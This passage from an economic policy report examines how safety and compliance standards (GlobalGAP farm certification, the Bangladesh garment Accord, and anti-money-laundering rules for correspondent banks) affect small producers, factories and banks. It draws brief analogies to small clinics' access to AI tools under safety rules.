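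Kenya's donor-funded groups had similar trouble. In *Development practice, agrifood standards, and smallholder certification*, Ouma concludes from research in Kenya and Ghana that farmers cannot maintain the system without a firm link to an exporter.

Holzapfel and Wollni found significant income gains from GlobalGAP certification among Thai farmers in producer-managed groups, but no comparable gains among those in exporter-managed groups or among smaller farmers in general. Farm size probably explains part of the difference. Adopters who ran their own systems had four times as much land as those who relied on an exporter, so they could spread the fixed costs over a larger crop. They were also richer and better educated.

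Bargaining power may explain some of the rest. An exporter that runs the system often owns the certificate too, and its contract may require the farmers to sell only to it. It can then recover its spending by keeping most of the gain from the better market. Farmers who hold their own certificate can offer their crop to another buyer. These explanations are hard to separate, because the farmers who could run a system also had the most land.

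Farmers in an exporter's group might still have good reason to stay, since they pay little and keep a reliable buyer. Similarly, a clinic could keep using an AI tool if its software firm handled a safety requirement on its behalf, but the firm could raise its fee by most of what the tool was worth to the clinic.

Evidence from Ghana also suggests that certification can help the farmers who have it. In *Assessing the trade and welfare effects of certification schemes*, Akrong, Akorsu and colleagues studied 224 mango farmers in southern Ghana. Certified farmers were less likely to sell to local traders and more likely to supply processors and exporters, and certification raised the quantity they sold to high-value markets by an estimated 12 percent. This estimate doesn't show how many farmers could afford to stay certified.

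Ghana's pineapple trade shows that growers can leave an export market for reasons other than a standard. Smallholders supplied more than half of the country's pineapple exports in 2004, 39 percent in the early 2010s and 30 percent by the end of that decade. Ouma, writing early in this decline, found that most of the displaced smallholders had lost their market because buyers switched to MD-2, a new pineapple variety, and that GlobalGAP was not the main cause.

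### More exports from fewer growers

Economists usually use a gravity model to study how a standard affects trade. The model predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the cost of trading, including distance and tariffs. Economists add the standard to the model and estimate how much trade changes with it, holding the other factors constant.

In the journal version of *Does GlobalGAP certification promote agrifood exports?*, Fiankor, Flachsbarth and colleagues (2020) applied such a model to exports of apples, bananas and grapes from 163 producing countries to 157 importing countries between 2010 and 2015. Certification increased exports, although the effect varied by product and destination. Growth in certified farm area contributed more to the increase than new certified producers did.

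The number of certified producers and the share of land they farm can give very different impressions of how widespread certification is. *Trade and Welfare Effects of Standards in Agricultural Markets* (Fiankor 2019), the thesis that includes this study, compares banana growers in Peru and Costa Rica. Peru had 4,010 certified producers, who farmed 56 percent of its banana land. Costa Rica had only 90, but they farmed 71 percent of its banana land, and the country produced and exported more bananas than Peru.

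Exports can rise while small producers leave. Suppose 1,000 certified growers farm half a hectare each, 500 hectares in total. If 700 of them drop out and two 250-hectare estates become certified, the certified area rises by 30 percent to 650 hectares, while the number of certified producers falls to 302. At equal yields, the country has more certified produce to sell, and its trade figures would not show that 700 growers had left. Figures on AI could mislead in the same way. The share of patients treated with a compliant tool might rise because a few large hospital groups had adopted it, even as many small clinics lost access.

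The finding about area is uncertain because the 2017 version of the study found the opposite. In that version, a 1 percent increase in the number of certified producers raised exports by 0.14 percent for apples, 0.07 percent for bananas and 0.20 percent for grapes. The same increase in certified area raised them by only 0.07, 0.01 and 0.05 percent. These estimates cover only exports to the EU and to members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 2017 version had no area data for countries with fewer than ten certified producers of a crop. The journal version estimated the missing areas and measured certified land as a share of all the land under each crop. This is a better measure, but the reversal suggests the result depends on how the data are handled. The trade statistics in both versions combine certified and uncertified fruit.

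Certification does not raise exports everywhere. The effect for bananas was small in the 2017 version, possibly because companies such as Dole and Chiquita already enforced high standards on their own plantations. Schuster and Maertens, cited by Fiankor and colleagues, followed 87 asparagus exporters in Peru over 18 years and could not confirm that certification affected their export performance.

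### When importers do not trust a country's regulator

A certificate may be most valuable to exporters whose governments inspect food badly, because a supermarket that distrusts a country's inspectors may still trust an independent auditor who applies a familiar standard. Fiankor, Martinez-Zarzoso and Brümmer (2018), in *Exports and governance*, tested this idea on apples, bananas and grapes that 134 countries exported to the EU and its close trading partners, such as Norway and Switzerland. They combined six indicators, including corruption, the rule of law and the quality of regulation, into a measure of "governance distance" between each exporter and importer.

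Countries traded less as this distance grew, but the loss was smaller for countries with GlobalGAP certification. The study's example is an increase of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between Austria's distance from the United States and its distance from Turkey. It reports that this cuts exports by 124 percent without certification and by about 51 percent with it. Exports cannot fall by more than 100 percent, and the error comes from reading logarithmic changes as ordinary percentages. Converted properly, the losses are about 71 percent without certification and 40 percent with it. Certification therefore offset a little under half of the lost trade, close to the "about 50%" in the study's summary.

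The model accounts for a country's overall strength as an exporter of each fruit, so the result does not simply reflect strong exporters getting certified. It could still reflect other advantages that matter most where governance is poor, such as foreign-owned plantations with established buyers. The effect also became statistically indistinguishable from zero in the authors' preferred type of model when they added importers from the rest of the world, where fewer retailers ask for the certificate.

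The main analysis recorded only whether a country was certified for a product. The most telling result for small producers came when the researchers instead used the number of certified producers, and the offsetting effect was no longer clear in their preferred type of model. They suggest that retailers care much more about whether a country has certification than about how widespread it is. If so, a few certified estates could secure much of the trade benefit for a country, and its exporters would have little commercial reason to certify anyone else.

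### Jobs on Senegal's export farms

*Trade, Standards, and Poverty* (Maertens and Swinnen, 2009) found that Senegal's vegetable exports grew sharply as standards rose, and that tighter standards led exporters to move production from contracted smallholders to their own estates. Smallholders' share of the country's bean exports fell from 95 percent in 1999 to 52 percent in 2005, according to the rural development magazine Rural 21 (2012).

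Smallholders may have sold more beans in 2005 than in 1999 even though their share of exports fell. Their sales would have dropped only if total exports had grown by less than 83 percent over those six years. Rural 21 reports that bean exports quadrupled, though possibly over a longer period.

A single multinational company began investing in the Senegal River Delta in 2003 and grew all its export tomatoes on its own farms rather than buying from smallholders. In *Globalisation and Poverty*, Maertens, Colen and Swinnen wrote that many people would consider this a "worst-case scenario", with strict foreign standards, one dominant company and no small suppliers. They still found significant welfare gains, because local people got jobs on the farms.

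Those gains lasted. Van den Broeck, Swinnen and Maertens (2016), in *Global Value Chains, Large-Scale Farming, and Poverty*, surveyed 255 households in the delta in 2006 and again in 2013. By then five export companies employed about 5,000 workers, 80 percent of them women, and 42 percent of households had someone working in the industry. Poverty in the area had fallen by almost 20 percentage points. The researchers compared changes in income within the same households as members moved into or out of these jobs, which removes the effect of fixed differences between households. A job on an export farm raised household income by 36 percent on average and by 57 percent for the poorest tenth. On this point the estates did better than the contract farming they replaced elsewhere in the country, which tends to exclude the poorest households.

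The comparison has limits. The delta's companies had never bought from smallholders, so the survey did not follow growers who had lost a contract, as growers in Kenya had. The surveyed households had mostly lived from rice, vegetables and livestock, and wages added to that income. The companies also leased land from rural communities. If a whole village lost grazing or farmland as a result, the 36 percent figure would not reflect it, because the method removes any change that affects everyone in a village equally.

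The gains also came from export farming as a whole, of which the standard was only one part. Colen, Maertens and Swinnen (2012), in *Private Standards, Trade and Poverty*, looked at certification separately among Senegalese bean and mango exporters. They found that it raised daily wages and lengthened periods of employment but did not make contracts more secure. Exporters told Colen that steadier sales and a longer export season were among the main advantages of certification, which would help explain the longer employment.

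Jobs can compensate a household that loses its place in the market only if the remaining companies need workers nearby. A clinic that loses an AI tool is a customer, and its patients would benefit little from growth at the larger hospitals that keep the tool unless they could travel to one.

### Standards for the home market

Thai exporters told Kersting and Wollni that it was hard to persuade farmers to comply, because farmers could still sell in local markets with almost no food-safety requirements. That alternative may not last, since by 2014 supermarkets and other modern shops already accounted for more than half of Thai food sales, and some had begun to ask for certificates of their own.

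One of the two main forms of national standard is a version of GlobalGAP adapted to local conditions, such as KenyaGAP or ChileGAP, which GlobalGAP's owners benchmark against their own standard and accept as equivalent. Adaptation can make compliance simpler or cheaper, but the requirements cannot be much weaker than GlobalGAP's. ThaiGAP, which Thai exporters promoted, gained this recognition in 2010, but its supporters later let it lapse because few growers wanted the certificate.

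GlobalGAP's localg.a.p. programme is meant as a first step for growers who are not ready for full certification, and ThaiGAP has a simpler version for domestic shops, with 167 requirements instead of 234. In *Thailand's agrifood industry moving one step at a time*, published by SNRD Asia, a Thai businessman with more than 20 years in the trade compares starting with an easier standard to finishing primary school before secondary school. He adds that even the national standard is not easy and that farmers need a lot of coaching.

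The Thai government's scheme, Q-GAP, was the most ambitious in scale. The government launched it in 2004 and aimed to certify at least 145,000 farmers by 2008. Exporters had a strong reason to use it, because officials checked for pesticide residues in every consignment that lacked a Q-GAP certificate but in only a tenth of certified produce. Some of the more expensive Thai supermarkets also required the certificate.

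Q-GAP never earned much trust. The same ministry certified the farms and accredited the certifiers, so nobody independent checked its work. The agencies responsible had too little money and too few staff to meet their targets, which led to brief training and lax audits. Exporters complained that a certificate could take more than a year. When researchers tested Q-GAP produce from Thai supermarkets, 57 percent exceeded European limits for pesticide residues. India's public scheme also lacked inspectors and laboratories. A government that copied an AI safety rule without paying for competent inspectors could issue similarly unreliable certificates.

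Thai supermarkets turned to the simpler version of ThaiGAP partly because they wanted a check independent of the ministry. The first 17 growers, all proposed by the supermarkets, received certificates at the end of 2015. Their farms ranged from 8 to 32 hectares, compared with a national average of 3.6. Some smallholders took part by growing under contract for these farms. If the supermarkets make the certificate compulsory, farmers who left GlobalGAP because they could sell at home will have to meet a similar standard in the domestic market. It has fewer requirements, but they won't have export prices to help pay for meeting them.

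## Bangladeshi garment factories under a binding buyers' agreement

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing at least 1,134 people. Weeks later, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract that obliged the brands to stop buying from any factory that refused to repair a dangerous building. A factory that refused could lose dozens of foreign customers at once, whereas a Kenyan or Thai farmer who gave up GlobalGAP could usually find another buyer.

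### How auditors passed Rana Plaza

At least 29 international brands bought clothes from the five factories in Rana Plaza. Like most of the industry, they relied on social audits, in which a commercial firm visits a factory, often for only a day or two, and checks it against a code of conduct on matters such as working hours, child labour and safety. The building was designed for shops and offices, and its upper floors were illegal.

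*Fig Leaf for Fashion* (Kelly, Miedema and colleagues, 2019), a report for a group that campaigns for garment workers, describes a June 2012 audit of Phantom Apparel, one of the factories. The auditor, an Indian affiliate of the German company TÜV Rheinland, praised the building's "good construction quality" and wrote that it had the legally required approvals. The audit also missed child labour. TÜV Rheinland later argued that social audits do not cover building safety, although the retailers' standard used in the audit called for a "safe and healthy workplace".

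At another factory, New Wave, auditors found warning signs and the buyer, the Canadian retailer Loblaw, ignored them. According to *Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025), Loblaw could have ordered an audit that covered the building's structure but chose a basic one. The audit firm, Bureau Veritas, still sent Loblaw photographs of the illegal floors in 2011. Over two years it reported 30 violations of Loblaw's code, including New Wave's failure to produce a business licence, but Loblaw followed up on none of them.

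Victims sued both companies in Ontario and lost. The first judge ordered the victims to pay more than C$2.3 million in costs. In 2018 the appeal court agreed that the auditor owed the workers no duty over the building's structure because it had not undertaken to inspect the structure, according to Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party*. Buyers and auditors worried about lawsuits therefore have a reason to keep audits narrow.

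A complaint against TÜV Rheinland under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies ended without agreement because the two sides differed too much over what social audits should do. *Final Statement of the German National Contact Point* (German Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2018) suggested that they discuss whether buyers should pay for audits instead of factory owners and whether audits should cover building safety, two questions the Accord had settled five years earlier.

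### What the brands signed

Labour groups had been trying to negotiate a binding agreement even before the Rana Plaza collapse made it much harder for buyers to defend refusing one. The American retailer Gap helped to draft an early version, but in October 2012 it chose to keep monitoring its own suppliers instead, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign.

Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), brands and unions each held up to three seats on a steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. A brand or union with a complaint against another signatory took it to the committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award. Because the retailer had accepted its duty by contract, a union did not have to persuade a judge that the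 retailer owed a duty to another company's employees, as the Rana Plaza victims had tried to do.

The committee appointed an independent safety inspector but could not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports. The inspector had two weeks to send each report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands, and at most six weeks to publish it with a repair plan. Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe. If a factory closed for repairs, the brands had to require it to keep paying its workers for up to six months.

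The brands paid for the inspections in proportion to how much they produced in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. For repairs, they only had to negotiate terms that made the work "financially feasible" for the factory, through better prices, loans, joint investment, donor money or direct payment. This duty, and a promise to maintain orders for two years where commercially viable, applied only to each brand's more important suppliers.

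| Supplier | Share of the brand's production in Bangladesh | What the factory had to accept | Financial help and steady orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | At least 30% | Inspection, repairs and safety training | Yes |
| Tier 2 | At least 65% together with Tier 1 | Inspection and repairs | Yes |
| Tier 3 (occasional or minor supplier) | No more than 35% | A limited first inspection and any repairs the inspector required | Only if the inspector found a high risk |

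If a factory refused to cooperate, each brand that bought from it had to warn it and eventually stop buying. Because the brands acted together, a factory had more to lose by refusing. Suppose a factory earns $25,000 a year from each of four buyers and needs repairs costing $200,000, or $40,000 a year over five years. If only one buyer insists on the repairs, the factory loses less by giving up that buyer. If all four insist, refusing costs $100,000 a year, so the repairs are worthwhile even without help. In the participation condition, the buyers have reduced m_o, the margin in the next best outlet. The factory still has to raise the $200,000, and the threat is weaker if the factory can replace the lost orders.

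Several American retailers refused to sign. Boudreau reports in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* that they objected to the unions' role and to binding arbitration. They formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had 29 members and covered between 600 and 700 factories. The Alliance was less binding on its members, but it could also cut off a factory from all of them at once. It suspended 179 factories in five and a half years, so its suppliers faced a real threat, although the total includes factories that joined and left at different times.

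### Repairs, and a boiler nobody checked

The Accord began with 40 brands and had 220 by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. An encyclopaedia article, *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, reports that by September 2019 factories had completed 90 percent of the repairs identified in the first inspections. Only 254 factories had completed all of them, though by another measure 1,120 were above 90 percent. An average like this can be high even if many factories still have one serious and expensive fault.

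At Multifabs, a factory in Dhaka, the Accord's inspectors found much more than social auditors did. In April 2014 the inspectors identified 102 hazards and published their report. By August 2016 the list had grown to 143, and the inspectors had confirmed that the factory had corrected 86 of them, or 60 percent. TÜV Rheinland, which audited the factory for one day under the retailers' standard, gave it a B for health and safety and required no follow-up.

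In July 2017 a boiler at Multifabs exploded and killed 13 people. Kelly and colleagues argue that the boiler was within the scope of TÜV Rheinland's audit, which appears to have relied on a maintenance schedule instead of examining the machinery. The Accord's inspections were much better than the audit, but they also missed the hazard because they did not cover boilers, which the Accord had left to government inspectors.

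### Who paid for the repairs

Factory owners complained about the cost. In a working paper, *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020) found that factories had paid for most of the repairs themselves, whereas Kenyan exporters had paid for most of their growers' upkeep. Some factories raised workers' production targets to recover the money, and others closed.

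Buyers were meanwhile pressing for lower prices. Kelly and colleagues cite Mark Anner's finding that the price paid to Bangladeshi suppliers fell by 13 percent between 2013 and 2018. This supports the owners' complaint that they had to spend more on safety while earning less per garment, although the figure does not separate Accord members from other buyers.

The unions responded by twice starting arbitration against brands to enforce the financial clause. They accused the brands of failing to make their suppliers meet repair deadlines and of failing to negotiate terms that the suppliers could afford. The brands settled both cases for what Kelly and colleagues call considerable sums. The settlements are good evidence that the duty had legal force, though two cases among some 200 brands do not establish how often the others fulfilled it.

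The clause also set no minimum contribution. The Accord kept confidential which brand bought from which factory, so outsiders could read about a factory's faults but not see which brand should have been helping. Factory owners were not parties to the Accord, so if a buyer refused to help, the owner depended on a union or another brand to bring the case. A clinic would be in the same position if a developer promised a large buyer that it would support small users but gave those users no right to enforce the promise.

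### An experiment with safety committees

After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required every factory with at least 50 workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to issue the detailed rules, and few factories complied.

Boudreau tested what would happen if buyers enforced this law. Working with the Alliance in 2017 and 2018, she randomly chose 41 factories for immediate enforcement and 43 to wait. Each factory in the first group had to send four committee members to a two-day training, write an action plan and prove it had carried out each step. Monitoring lasted six months, and a factory that kept failing to report risked suspension. Researchers visited all 84 factories at the start, after about five months and after about ten.

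At the second visit, enforcement had raised compliance with the law by 0.22 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, this would move a median factory to about the 59th percentile. A broader index of safety conditions and awareness rose by 0.16 standard deviations, and the share of workers visiting the factory clinic fell by 15 to 16 percent. Factories recorded slightly more injuries, mostly minor, perhaps because workers were more willing to report them. By the third visit, the gain in compliance remained, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

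Boudreau found no loss of wages or jobs, and the results make a productivity drop of more than about 3 percent unlikely. This partly answers the owners' objection. They also feared that workers would eventually use the committees to bargain over pay, which a study lasting less than a year could not test.

Enforcement worked best in factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. A clinic with no one to keep records might respond the same way to an AI requirement, however strictly a buyer enforced it. The experiment measures the effect of enforcing one rule in factories that the Alliance already supervised, not the effect of the Accord, its arbitration clause or the building repairs.

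### Wages and working conditions

*The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023), the published version of the study, estimates the effect of the wider response to Rana Plaza using six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey. It first measures how much more conditions and pay changed for garment workers than for other workers in the districts with most of the export factories, then subtracts the same difference in other districts. This removes changes that affected a whole district and changes that affected garment workers everywhere.

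Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations and wages rose by about 10 percent. These estimates reflect everything that happened after the collapse, including a 77 percent increase in the garment industry's minimum wage in December 2013. Only an estimated 4.6 percent of garment workers had been earning less than the new minimum, so the increase cannot explain much of the 10 percent wage growth unless it also raised the pay of more senior workers. It may have done so, because the industry has a separate minimum for each of seven grades.

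The result on wages is less certain than the result on working conditions. The 2020 working paper compared garment workers with workers in a weighted mix of other industries and found that women's wages rose at first but had fallen by 20 to 25 percent by 2016. Conditions improved in both versions of the paper, by 0.45 standard deviations in the 2020 version. The index in that version covered sick leave, maternity leave, injuries, abuse and reported dangers, so it could have risen even if no building had become stronger.

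Kelly and colleagues cite a 6.5 percent fall in real wages after the December 2013 increase. This need not contradict the published study, because inflation can erode part of a pay rise and still leave garment workers better off relative to other workers than they were before the collapse.

### Factories outside the lists

The Accord covered all suppliers that made products for its members, and brands had to declare their subcontractors. But a factory with too many orders might pass some of the work to a second factory without telling the brand, and inspectors would then have no reason to visit the second factory. Industry experts generally believe that conditions in these subcontracting factories are worse. Loblaw had approved New Wave as a subcontractor and visited it, so undeclared subcontracting was not the problem there.

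Estimates of how many factories were uncovered depend on what researchers count. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly, cited in Bossavie and colleagues' working paper, estimated that 54 percent of Bangladesh's garment factories in 2015 were unregistered and received orders indirectly. Boudreau reports that the Accord and the Alliance together covered 60 to 70 percent of the sector and left the rest to the government.

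The two figures may be compatible, because the covered factories were large. Accord brands bought from about 1,700 factories in Bangladesh under a later agreement, according to the International Accord. Even if no factory was on both lists, adding the Alliance's 700 gives about 2,400, less than half of the more than 5,000 factories in the working paper. Those 2,400 could still have employed most of the workers. Boudreau's total may also exclude unregistered factories, in which case the two programmes covered less than 60 to 70 percent of the industry.

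The evidence on whether work moved to uncovered factories is indirect. The number of factories registered with the main exporters' association fell after the collapse, while garment employment dipped and had recovered by 2015. Workers must therefore have moved to either larger registered factories or unregistered ones. In their published study, Bossavie and colleagues describe an increased reluctance to subcontract to smaller factories, which makes a move to larger registered factories more likely. The labour force survey cannot settle the question because it does not record whether a worker's factory was on a brand's list.

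Small factories may also have disappeared altogether. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* (Grier, Mahmood and Powell, 2023) estimates that the response to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3 percent fewer garment factories by 2016. The paper compares the country with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison cases that stands in for Bangladesh without the disaster, so the estimate includes factories that never opened as well as those that closed. It also includes the effects of lost orders from nervous buyers, the minimum wage and everything else that followed the collapse, so the two safety agreements cannot account for all of it. It is still the strongest evidence in this case that safety gains for some workers came with the exclusion of other firms.

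### The government and the agreement's present form

Officials and factory owners also disliked foreign brands and unions acting as a regulator in Bangladesh. To address this objection, the Accord committed its signatories to follow the government's fire safety plan, consult the labour ministry and help train state inspectors. The state's poor inspection record was also a practical argument for outside inspection. Before 2013, the state announced its visits in advance and could take up to three years to return to a factory where it had found violations.

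In 2020 the Accord's inspections passed to the RMG Sustainability Council, a national body made up of factory owners, brands and unions. This gave owners a say over the inspections that they did not have under the original steering committee. The state has also become more active, and in July 2026 its inspectors stopped production at three garment factories because their buildings were unsafe (Singsit, 2026, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*).

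The brands' commitments remain legally binding. A new international agreement and a separate one for Bangladesh took effect on 1 November 2023, according to the International Accord. The international agreement runs for three years and renews automatically for three more. The International Accord reports that this agreement had 300 signatories by September 2026, the most of any version, and that they bought from more than 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The union federation IndustriALL says four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss, do not intend to sign the renewed agreement there. A Pakistani factory that sells mainly to those four would have much less to lose by refusing repairs.

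## Banks in poor countries under anti-money-laundering rules

A bank in a small economy may improve its controls against money laundering and still lose the foreign bank that handles its payments abroad, whereas a Bangladeshi factory that finished its repairs could expect to keep its foreign customers. The foreign bank earns little from such a client and could face a very large fine if criminals used the account, so it may close the account, which bankers call de-risking.

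### How a payment crosses a border

Most payment systems work in one country and one currency. A bank in Tonga that wants to handle US dollars therefore needs an account at a bank inside the American system. The bank that provides the account is called the correspondent, and the bank that uses it is called the respondent.

Suppose a Tongan company sells fish to an American importer. The importer's bank sends the dollars to the Tongan bank's correspondent, which adds them to the Tongan bank's account and notifies the Tongan bank, usually over the SWIFT messaging network. The Tongan bank then pays the exporter. A payment out of Tonga follows the same steps in reverse. If no correspondent links two countries directly, the money must pass through a bank in a third country, which usually costs more. Correspondents also handle letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the seller once the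 goods have shipped as agreed.

A correspondent bank moves money for people it has never met. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects it to check its clients and identify everyone involved in a payment. Governments enforced such rules weakly until after the 2008 financial crisis. The United States then fined HSBC $1.9 billion for money laundering in December 2012. In June 2014 it fined BNP Paribas $8.9 billion, about eight times what the bank had set aside, for violating sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. That year the US Department of Justice made clear that American courts could hear cases over any transaction, anywhere, that threatened the integrity of the US financial system.

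Anti-money-laundering rules respond to a real danger. *A decade of dark money* (Cruz Chaves, 2026) describes how Deutsche Bank allowed lapses in its controls on correspondent banking while trying to become a market leader in international payments, and paid millions of euros in fines. *U.S. banks may need to blacklist UAE branches of Banque Misr* (Pape, 2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, 103 Iranian front companies moved $1.8 billion through the Egyptian bank's Emirati branches.

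### Why closing the account is the cheapest way to comply

The table gives an example with invented figures. A correspondent has two client banks, and a serious failure involving either would bring a fine of $500 million.

| Each year | Small client bank | Large client bank |
|---|---|---|
| Fees the correspondent earns | $60,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Cost of checking the client | $50,000 | $200,000 |
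| Chance of a fine | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected fine | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Profit or loss | −$40,000 | $1,550,000 |

The correspondent keeps the large client and closes the small account, even though the large client is five times more likely to cause a fine. If the fine were only $20 million, the expected fine on the small account would be $2,000 a year, and the correspondent would make $8,000 a year from it. If doubling the cost of checks halved the risk, the yearly loss on the account would still grow to $65,000.

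The small bank could offer to pay more, but in this example it would have to pay $100,000 a year, two-thirds more than before, for the correspondent to break even. The correspondent might still refuse, because the chance of such a rare fine is hard to estimate and a bank that offers far more than the usual fee may have something to hide. If the correspondent closes the account, it loses only the fee. The exporters and families who relied on the account bear most of the loss, which the correspondent does not consider in its decision. Unlike the brands that signed the Accord, a correspondent has no duty to help a client bank meet the cost. A company that hosts an AI model and is liable for its customers' misuse could have a similar reason to refuse a small clinic.

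### Which countries lost correspondents

In *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Rice and von Peter (2020) counted "active correspondents" from SWIFT messages. A country whose banks exchange messages with three banks in the United States has three active correspondents there, and its total is the sum over all the countries it deals with. The worldwide total fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments grew. Every region lost correspondents, from 12 percent in Northern America to 30 percent in Latin America. The number of country-to-country links fell more slowly, from 10,800 to 9,800.

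Countries with weak governance lost more of their correspondent banks. Those that FATF repeatedly listed as high-risk lost 20 to 25 percentage points more of their correspondents than others. A country whose corruption score was worse by 20 points, about one standard deviation, lost roughly 4 percent more. Faster economic growth and growing trade reduced the losses. The size of a country's economy made little difference to the rate of decline, but a small country starts with fewer correspondents, so losing one does it more harm.

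These results come from a simple comparison of countries, which Rice and von Peter call preliminary. The comparison cannot show whether correspondents dropped only the riskiest banks in a country or all of them. This matters because FATF lists whole countries, so a careful bank in a listed country shares its reputation with careless ones. GlobalGAP certificates partly solved the same problem for fruit exporters.

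Few countries lost access to international payments completely. Rice and von Peter used deposits between banks to infer which countries could still send payments to one another in 2018. In at least 14 percent of country pairs, the sending country held deposits in the receiving one. Another 74 percent could connect through one intermediary country and 6 percent through two. Eight places could not receive payments by these routes, and four Pacific islands could not send them either. Routes identified this way may still be slow or expensive.

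Trade Treasury Payments' *Engineering resilience* cites BIS data showing that the world lost about a quarter of its correspondent relationships between 2011 and 2022, and reports that the decline had slowed by 2024 and 2025. It describes the growing dependence on a few large banks as a more serious problem now than the number of relationships. The World Bank (2024) puts the decline over a decade at 60 percent in the Pacific and 30 percent worldwide. Its worldwide figure is higher than the one from the BIS data, but on either figure the Pacific lost relationships at least twice as fast as the world as a whole.

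### What happened to exporters

When a bank loses a correspondent, local companies would suffer little if they could easily switch to another bank. *Broken Relationships* (2023) tested whether companies were harmed in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. Borchert, De Haas and colleagues asked 23 banks which correspondents they had lost, located the banks' branches and linked them to exporting companies in the same towns. They compared companies in towns where a bank had lost a correspondent with similar companies in towns where no bank had yet lost one. The matched sample contained 23,751 companies in 706 towns and cities.

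Companies in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss and 35.2 points less likely four years later. After two years their export revenue, including companies that had stopped exporting, was 53 percent lower. They gradually sold more at home, but not enough to make up the difference. Four years after the loss they employed 11.8 percent fewer people than similar companies elsewhere.

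The size of the effect depends on how the researchers linked companies to banks. *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024), a column by Borchert and De Haas, gives results from a later version of the study that used each company's main bank instead of its town. The chance of exporting fell by 5.2 percentage points at first. After four years it was down 19.8 points, and export revenue was 57 percent lower. A bank's own clients should suffer more than the average company in the same town, so the town-based estimate of 35 points looks high. However, data on main banks mostly cover larger companies, which may explain part of the gap. Small and young companies suffered most, as did clients of banks that started with few correspondents.

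A badly run bank might lose its correspondents and also serve its borrowers poorly, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of losing correspondents. The researchers adjusted for local banks' capital and lending, and found that affected and unaffected towns were similar beforehand. One of their two statistical methods showed small differences in exporting before the accounts closed, so the comparison is not perfect. The finding that companies lost exports is still convincing because it holds whichever way they linked companies to banks.

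Competitors did not fully replace the lost sales. The version of *Broken Relationships* due to appear in the *Review of Financial Studies*, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, reports that some companies closed and that the losses reduced the most exposed countries' total exports of particular products. Across 17 countries in emerging Europe, export growth was 8 percentage points lower, and import growth 24 points lower, where many correspondent banks had left than where few or none had. All these countries are richer than many of those at risk, and a country with only two or three correspondents could be hit harder.

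### Safety rules or low profits

Banks and officials disagree about how much the rules contributed to the withdrawal. In a 2017 survey by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, about 40 percent of banks said they had ended relationships because their business strategy had changed. About a third cited low profitability, including the cost of the required checks, and 22 percent cited compliance or reputation.

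Client banks put more of the blame on the rules. Borchert and colleagues surveyed 91 of them in 28 economies in 2019, and 37 percent said the main reason for the decline was that the business was too small to justify the extra checks. Another 32 percent named stricter enforcement against money laundering and terrorist financing, and only 3 percent named weaker demand from their own customers. A client bank does not always know why it lost an account, and it might rather blame foreign rules than its own controls.

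The two explanations overlap, since a check that costs $50,000 makes an account unprofitable only if the fees are small. In the numerical example, the correspondent would have kept the small client if the fees had been larger or the possible fine smaller. The timing suggests that enforcement mattered. Correspondent banking within each country-to-country link was no more concentrated in 2014 than in 2012, but it became steadily more concentrated after the BNP Paribas fine. However, relationships had been disappearing since 2011, and Borchert and colleagues say that the fine accelerated an existing decline. Banks also did not avoid every country with legal risks. Rice and von Peter found that years under US sanctions had no clear effect, and a few countries that had long been under sanctions gained correspondents.

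The World Bank's *Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* (2024) attributes the withdrawal of correspondent banks from the Pacific to both the small scale of the business and tougher enforcement. Australia's financial intelligence agency found in 2017 that the money Pacific migrants sent home carried a low overall risk of abuse. But none of the six island countries assessed between 2018 and 2023 scored above "moderate" for supervising its banks or for the banks' own controls. A correspondent could therefore leave because of the official ratings, even though most of the payments were harmless. The World Bank concludes that better compliance is necessary but not sufficient to keep correspondents, because governments cannot fix the small size of their markets.

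### Where the payments go instead

Most countries that lost correspondent banks received more money from migrants in 2018 than in 2012. Fewer banks may have been handling more payments, or some of the money may have moved to less regulated channels, such as informal cash networks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Rice and von Peter warn that a shift to such channels would weaken the controls that the rules were meant to strengthen, but they have no direct measure of these flows.

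Some substitutes are legal and cheap. A Tongan in Auckland can buy a voucher in New Zealand dollars from Tonga Development Bank, and a relative in Tonga can collect the equivalent amount. No money crosses the border at that point, and sending $200 costs less than 4 percent. Migrants in Australia and New Zealand otherwise paid an average of 8.7 to 11.2 percent to send money to Samoa, Vanuatu and Tonga in early 2024, compared with 6.4 percent worldwide. Remittances equal 43 percent of Tonga's national income, so these charges noticeably reduce what many households have to live on.

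### Shared registers and proportionate rules

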